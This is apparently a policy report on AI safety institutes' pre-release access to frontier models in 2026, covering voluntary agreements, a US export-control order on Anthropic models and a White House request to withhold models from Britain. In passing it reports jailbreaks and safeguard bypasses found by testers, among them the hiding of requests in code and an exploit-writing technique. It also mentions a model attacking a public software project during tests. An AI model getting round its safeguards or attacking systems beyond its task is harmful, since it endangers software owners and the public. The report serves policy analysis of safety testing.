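Developers take part voluntarily, and their best-documented reason is that AISI finds faults in their products. The institute is publicly funded, and none of the published terms requires a developer to pay for its tests.

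In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described what they had gained from their voluntary agreements. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's article by Whittaker, summarises their accounts. AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that protected two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. They found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and ways of hiding a dangerous request in code. Anthropic changed the design of the system in response.

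AISI also tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models trained to help without refusing, and the reasoning of the program that monitored them for safety. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made repairs. Both companies chose what to publish, so these accounts probably show the collaboration at its best. But the repairs were specific, and the companies would otherwise have had to find the faults themselves or pay someone else to.

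Government testers also know things that private testers may not. Microsoft says it made its agreements because tests for national-security risks need expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Even a company that can hire good hackers can't easily hire people with current classified knowledge of biological weapons or of hostile states' methods.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to grant access. Microsoft wrote that rigorous testing is essential to public trust in advanced AI. A government institute is a more credible tester than a contractor the developer pays.

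The memoranda also suggest that the companies want good relations with the government, a large customer. Anthropic's covers the use of AI to help citizens find government information and services. OpenAI's extends to justice, defence, education and a possible role in Britain's new data-centre zones. Google's includes a "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. All three contain wording meant to keep the memorandum from affecting later government purchasing. Even so, cooperating with a government's safety institute makes it easier to sell to that government.

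Developers may also want their rivals tested. Testing takes staff time and can complicate a launch, which puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors skip it. There is less direct evidence for this motive than for the others, although complaints about AISI's speed in 2024 show that companies worry about delay. Voluntary agreements do little to ensure that rivals are tested, because a rival can decline to sign one, or sign and then share its model late.

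Most of these reasons favour the institutes that are best at testing. A developer gets useful bug reports from AISI because AISI has skilled staff, experience with earlier models and links to British intelligence. A newer institute has to persuade a developer to spend time on it before it can offer much in return.

### Institutes in Asia and Australia

There appears to be no public record of the Japanese, South Korean or Singaporean institute testing an American frontier model before its release. AISI was the only foreign government body to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, so none of these three did.

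In October 2025, when Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo, it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute on evaluation methods. Such cooperation can lead to early access, as it did in Britain, but it can also be done entirely with public models.

The Japanese government has since sought closer ties. In June 2026 it published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only about six months after adopting the original. The draft called for more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, partly because of the risk of cyberattacks using models like Mythos, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan would ask American AI companies for early information about software flaws, which would help it repair its own systems but would not allow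 the institute to measure what the models can do.

Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, were among the original 16 in the Seoul commitments. Their home government is South Korea's, so the commitments favour the Korean institute as an evaluator of Korean models, but not of American ones. No Japanese or Singaporean company was in the original group.

The three institutes have had more opportunity to work on models that are already public. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to exchange information on safety tests and build an international research network, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included all three Asian countries, as well as Britain, the United States and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

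The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, whose results were ready for the San Francisco meeting. The test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone could run without permission because Meta had published its parameters. The testers examined the model's general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make up information that was not in a text it was given.

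A second exercise used two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to compare how well safeguards worked in ten languages. A third, in 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. None of these exercises required a developer to give anyone early access. The institutes ran them to improve their methods. Institutes in different countries can get different results from the same model because they word their questions or grade the answers differently, so agreeing on methods helps prepare anyone who later receives an unreleased model.

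Industry projects offer something similar. Microsoft is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend AILuminate, a set of public safety tests, to more languages and cultures. The project doesn't provide pre-deployment access, but it could reveal weaknesses that English-speaking testers would miss, and it gives Asian evaluators something to offer developers that AISI may lack.

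Australia's experience shows that a memorandum alone does not guarantee early access. Anthropic signed one with the Australian Government on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), the same month it announced Mythos Preview. The memorandum provides for "technical exchanges" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but it has no legal effect and no clause on early access. The institute did not receive Mythos Preview, though it was still being set up in late May.

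Australia signed another memorandum that month, with Britain. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries' institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and good testing practice, and to do joint research. For a small institute, this may be the quickest way to learn about unreleased models. That route depends on AISI keeping its own access, and probably on developers allowing AISI to pass on what it finds.

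### When a developer is willing but its government objects

All these agreements depend on the developer's home government supporting, or at least tolerating, testing abroad. That condition failed in September 2026, when the White House wanted American agencies to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies".

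The United States could have cited the Bletchley statement's passage on governments' role in testing models developed within their countries, and Britain could have cited the passage on governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. The statement does not rank the two principles. The Seoul commitments are closer to the American position, since they give a special place only to home governments.

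The US government is not a party to the developers' memoranda with Britain, and the memoranda do not cover what happens if it objects. The Technology Prosperity Deal is between the US and British governments, but it contains no promise about access to models and had been suspended since December. The 2024 memorandum between the institutes is the most relevant agreement, but according to its published summary, information sharing is subject to national law.

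Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, because the Trump administration changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could once again share new models with AISI without clashing with the administration. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access. Even Google's memorandum, which provides for 36 months of "priority technical access", would not legally prevent the company from withholding its next model if Washington asked again.

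## The June 2026 export-control order

Three months before the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models by legal order. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

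At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government.

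The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a more selective shutdown was impractical because an AI company knows a customer's email and internet addresses but doesn't ask about citizenship, and customers can easily disguise their location.

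Anthropic's other models stayed available. Roughly 200 organisations had received access to Mythos Preview since April, and some kept using it during the shutdown, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

### Two accounts of the cause

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

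*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the administration's account and Anthropic's. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account. He said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety.

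In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The two reasons are compatible, since a bypass is more dangerous if a hostile agency can use it.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model tested could also produce the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter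 calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than that of the administration, which has not published any tests. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and its comparison covers only the reported technique, not what a skilled attacker might have developed from it. Anthropic also did not answer Sacks's most damaging charge, that it refused a request to act, in either of its two public statements.

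S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says, however, that CAISI's researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but that finding makes a worldwide ban harder to explain.

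Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Trump said a week later that he did not see the company as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

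### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5 in a letter. Organisations on an attached list could use the model, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained under export control and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

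On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, but Lutnick said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the controls "are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* described Fable 5 as already back in June, with nationality checks, but Anthropic said it had suspended the model for all users on 12 June and would restore it globally on 1 July.

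The withdrawal came with conditions. DW, relaying a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, and Spencer Fane list the same three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the US government on protocols and standards for its current and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The detailed terms are not public, and Spencer Fane points out that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and no appeal procedure.

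Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research and help with a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so they may go beyond what Lutnick required.

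The commitment on future models matters most to foreign institutes. It gives the US government a say in how Anthropic releases those models. The published wording leaves open whether giving a foreign tester access to an unreleased model counts as a "release".

The end of the licence requirement did not immediately restore everyone's access. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. ENISA did not begin testing the model until September. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety.

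### AISI and the request for a British exemption

Neither Anthropic nor the British government has said publicly whether AISI lost access. The order's wording covered AISI, because a British government body is a foreign person. The exemption of 26 June probably did not include it, since Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations. AISI would therefore have needed a licence to use either model between 12 and 30 June, and there is no public sign that it had one.

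On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say whether AISI still had access. It probably did not, since Anthropic had disabled the models even for American customers. Any loss of access was temporary, because AISI was running Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when its testing incident began.

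AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards for the same kind of weakness that had alarmed the US government. If AISI did lose access, the order interrupted those tests.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, reportedly asked the White House to exempt British nationals and companies. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical", according to an extract in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Another unnamed source gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the House of Lords, a minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and declined to discuss American export decisions.

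City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any relaxation was more likely to apply globally than to Britain alone. This proved right, at least for Fable 5, which British users regained at the same time as everyone else.

The refusal was a policy choice, because Commerce had a practical way to make exceptions. Ten days after the official called a national exemption illogical, the department exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign staff. It could have added AISI to that list without exempting Britain as a whole.

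### The legal steps behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. For much of the system, the bureau publishes lists of controlled categories, where a company can look up whether its product needs a licence.

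The bureau can bypass the list by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that they did not have to approve such a letter and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

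Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user, or serving a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

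On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, questioned both grounds in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same abilities.

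A licence requirement applies only to an export or a similar transfer. The regulations cover sending an item out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, and passing it to someone else within a foreign country.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, known as a deemed export. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. This rule extended the order to foreign engineers at Anthropic's own offices.

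### Why lawyers call the order novel

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The closest precedent was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, which extended export controls to model weights but did not control the use of a model whose weights stayed with the developer. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

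The regulations' definition of "technology" causes a further difficulty. It covers information required to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile part is technology because a manufacturer needs it to make the part. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

The treatment of remote use is a larger break with past practice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June.

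Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to copy its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

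The Harvard essay responds by citing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction is not enough in the case of object code, it should not be enough for a model. This argument is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, since the exclusion concerns deemed exports. For users abroad, the better argument is that the model has not left the country.

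Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to use controlled hacking tools, and an answer sent to London has crossed a border. But this theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers, not all use of a model. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The letter also named the models, not their output, as the controlled items.

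Commerce based a worldwide restriction partly on a rule about specific countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities were a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

None of this proves that the order was unlawful. Rozenshtein called its legal authority plausible, while doubting that remote use was an export.

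### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed Canadians who worked from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

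Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers discussed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026) and mentioned no ruling on the order's legality. The case therefore sets no precedent for or against a future order.

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet or another network connection, according to a summary in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August.

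Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would not otherwise have thought it necessary. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. If the bill became law, it would greatly strengthen Commerce's case on remote use, but Commerce would still have to show that a particular model was a controlled item.

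### How the law would apply to a tester in London

Suppose an American developer lets AISI test an unreleased model whose weights stay on servers in Virginia. A British researcher in London types in prompts and reads the answers.

The developer needs no licence unless a control covers the model. The June letter applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Commerce has withdrawn it. But suppose Commerce sends the developer a new letter that names this model and otherwise repeats the June wording.

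On a broad reading of the law, letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. The session in London is then an export, and the developer must get a licence before it begins. Having an American citizen do the testing in London would not remove the need for a licence, because the June wording covered any destination worldwide as well as any foreign person. If the British researcher flew to California and used the model at the developer's office, that would be a deemed export.

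On a narrow reading, only a transfer of the technology itself counts as an export. The researcher receives only answers, so neither the session in London nor the one in California needs a licence. The developer would need one to send AISI a copy of the weights, because that would put the technology itself on a computer in Britain. It is less certain whether the private interface that AISI used in June required a licence, because the output probabilities it provided reveal more than an ordinary answer but far less than the weights.

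The theory that a model's answers can be controlled technology would be especially awkward for a safety institute such as AISI, which, unlike most customers, asks models for working cyberattacks, often with the safeguards off. Mayer Brown suggests that the government may have been concerned only with models' offensive output, not with AI models generally. Commerce would then control fewer models, but they would be the ones AISI most needs to test.

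American officials might try to help AISI by running its tests themselves. The R Street Institute observed that the June order did not stop an American from querying a model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. CAISI could perhaps have done this for AISI if the model had been running. But if dangerous answers are controlled technology, sending them to London could also require a licence.

A developer that receives such a letter cannot safely rely on the narrow reading while the legal question is unsettled. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June export-control order but obeyed it within hours, under threat of criminal penalties. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order. Even if a court adopted the narrow reading,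 AISI could miss the whole period before a model's release while waiting for the ruling.

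## The 2026 request to hold models back from Britain

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, and Anthropic appears to have complied. The US government published no text, start date or legal basis for this request, unlike its June export-control order, which also restricted foreign testing and had all three.

### Why a company might not refuse

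Developers lost little by agreeing to the request. Their memoranda with Britain create no legal duties, so they faced no penalty from the British government for withholding a model.

Refusing was riskier because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when he withdrew the June order. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for its future models. Officials would not have needed to threaten Anthropic in September, since the company had already seen them shut down its best models within hours. OpenAI knew that Commerce could send it the same kind of letter.

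The White House also had a say in who could buy the most capable models. In June, two of its offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that needs officials to approve its next group of customers has a commercial reason to keep those officials happy.

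The companies also wanted influence over the testing rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, which means comparing versions of a model during development. The administration had not publicly confirmed any conditions on federal funding or government purchasing, so there is no public evidence that it used either as a threat.

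All of these are reasons the companies had to agree. Neither company has said which of them mattered, if any did.

A request is also harder to challenge than an order. In June, members of Congress could question the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter, and an Anthropic customer could sue over it. In September there was no published document, so a critic would first have had to prove what officials had asked for, and then that a company had acted on it.

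### From the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5.1 to all its customers that day and described Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with its "full cyber and bio capabilities retained" (AWS, 2026). AISI could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it did not have Mythos 5.1, which it would need to measure those capabilities.

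Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Customers applied through two programmes, one for cyber defenders and one for life scientists. Anthropic had developed the second with the US government.

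OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand, two days later.

About a week after the Mythos 5.1 release, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to eWeek, people told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government. The Next Web reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

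The Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch, but Claude 3 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 also reached the public before AISI had tested them. There was no sign, however, that the US government was involved in those cases.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with the company and had "only last week" tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

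On 22 September Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Politico reported the White House request on 24 September. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering the models released on 22 September.

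A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first because the developers were American, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a republished Reuters story.

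Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

AISI kept working on the models it already had. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations. On 23 October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a public software project during the tests that led to AISI's August incident report. The White House request was about new models, and there is no sign that AISI had to give up old ones.

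On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision.

### How long the interruption lasted

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the interruption as 17 days, measured from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The policy could have lasted considerably longer, because neither the date of the request nor the date of the decision to drop it is public.

Some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for 40 days before the reported reversal, counting from its release. This is a better measure of the disadvantage to Britain, but it may not be how long AISI went without the model, which AISI may have received before or after 11 October.

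No public record appears to show whether or when AISI received Mythos 5.1. De Zoete's acknowledgement shows that AISI still lacked the model at some point in September. By late November, AISI had not listed an evaluation of the model among its publications, but it keeps some of its work private, so it could have tested the model without publishing anything.

This is difficult to settle because the British government does not usually comment on which models it is testing. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question which developers had given AISI their newest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

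If AISI never received Mythos 5.1, its next chance to test Anthropic's most capable model came with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, 69 days after releasing Mythos 5.1.

Both counts also leave out the time before 1 September. AISI had examined early checkpoints of Mythos 5 before its release in June and would presumably have wanted to do the same with Mythos 5.1. Once Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, pre-deployment access to it was no longer possible, so the October reversal could allow such access only for later models.

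### Possible explanations

Anthropic may have decided on its own not to share Mythos 5.1. The best evidence is that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. If OpenAI was free to share its model, Anthropic may have been too. AISI's August testing incident also gave Anthropic a possible motive, because a developer might reasonably have wanted better security before sending a stronger model. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic raised this concern.

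Other evidence makes a purely commercial or technical decision unlikely. Anthropic had given AISI Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 linked international access to coordination with the US government, more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. Politico treated the withholding as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that an order from the White House prompted the withholding. That may be right, but no published account dates the request, so it is not certain that the request came first.

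A second possibility is that the White House applied a general rule that US agencies test every model first, which is how the administration official described it. Britain could still test models before release under such a rule, if US agencies finished early enough. For example, if a developer finishes a model four weeks before its planned launch and US agencies need three weeks to review it, AISI gets one week. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets no time to test before release. GPT-6 Astra is consistent with such a rule, because US agencies may have finished testing it in time for AISI to test it before release.

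The Cabinet Office's statement fits this account. If AISI tested GPT-6 Astra "last week", that was at most a few days before its 3 September launch, although testing may have started earlier.

The 30-day review in Trump's June executive order could produce the same sequence, because it comes before organisations outside the government receive a model, as the Miami Herald noted. The order is voluntary and may have inspired the request, but it did not require companies to withhold anything from Britain.

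A rule about testing order does not fully explain why AISI lacked Mythos 5.1, however. American organisations outside the government had the model from 1 September, which suggests that any federal review was over by then, but AISI still lacked it after that date. The official's other reason, securing US systems first, may account for the extra delay. Finding and repairing weaknesses in important software can take much longer than testing a model, so an institute that has to wait for the repairs could remain without access well after release.

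The official's claim that the policy had covered "every new frontier model" is also doubtful, because AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 without any reported delay. US agencies may have tested both models first, but if so, they left AISI enough time to run its own tests.

The third explanation is that officials were worried about the hacking ability of one model. Mythos 5.1 was an obvious candidate. It succeeded a model that the government had restricted in June, and the White House's cybersecurity office made the September request. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the website LessWrong, judged Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release, "by a healthy margin".

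GPT-6 Astra seriously weakens this explanation, because AISI tested the model even though OpenAI, according to Jones, rated its hacking ability as "critical". The request Politico described also covered new models from both companies. If officials had been worried only about Mythos 5.1, they would not have needed to ask OpenAI for anything.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra to the public, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organisations. If the government had a say in that list, AISI could have been excluded along with other foreign bodies. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1.

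ENISA's exclusion also counts against the lawyer Preston Byrne's suggestion that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The official quoted by Politico did not mention British speech rules, and a dispute over those rules would not explain why an EU agency lacked access to the same model.

The evidence best fits a general American preference for testing first, which affected Anthropic before OpenAI. Anthropic had made promises to the government in June and was releasing a model to a restricted list, so it had more reason to wait for approval. This explanation is an inference. The main uncertainty is when the White House made its request. If officials contacted both companies in August, OpenAI either met their conditions in time or ignored them. If they made the request after 3 September, it cannot explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos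 5.1 before release, although officials may have raised the matter with the company earlier.

### Why Washington changed its position

The only reported cause of the reversal is British lobbying. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report, the administration restored access after behind-the-scenes efforts by Narayan. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Politico had linked only the first two companies to the request.

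The US government does not appear to have explained the reversal, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. The policy changed after Narayan lobbied, but it is not known whether officials changed it because of what he said.

Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety. It noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But a government can demand more information from domestic companies without wanting to share their models abroad. Butcher observed that Trump still wanted developers largely to police themselves, and that companies had recently signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington.

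The original reason for the request may no longer have applied. By 11 October Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks, which gave US agencies time to review it and begin repairs. AISI had also described its improved testing security on 1 October, which would have helped if officials were worried about another incident. No official has publicly linked either development to the decision.

Britain may also have had something to offer the United States, because it was due to hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The day after the reported reversal, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. The United States might have preferred a cooperative AISI in discussions of those standards, but there is no evidence that this affected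 the decision.

The terms of the reversal are equally unclear. According to the reports, developers may share models but are not required to. The reports do not explain whether AISI may test at the same time as US agencies or must wait for them to finish. If it must wait, the White House gave up less than "reversal" suggests.

### Access to models released since

The public evidence on later models is uneven.

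| Model | Released | Evidence of AISI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | No public evidence of testing before release |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 9 November | A section on AISI's tests in Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 1 December | Results with safeguards off, published after release |
| Gemini 4 | By early December | No public evidence of testing before release |

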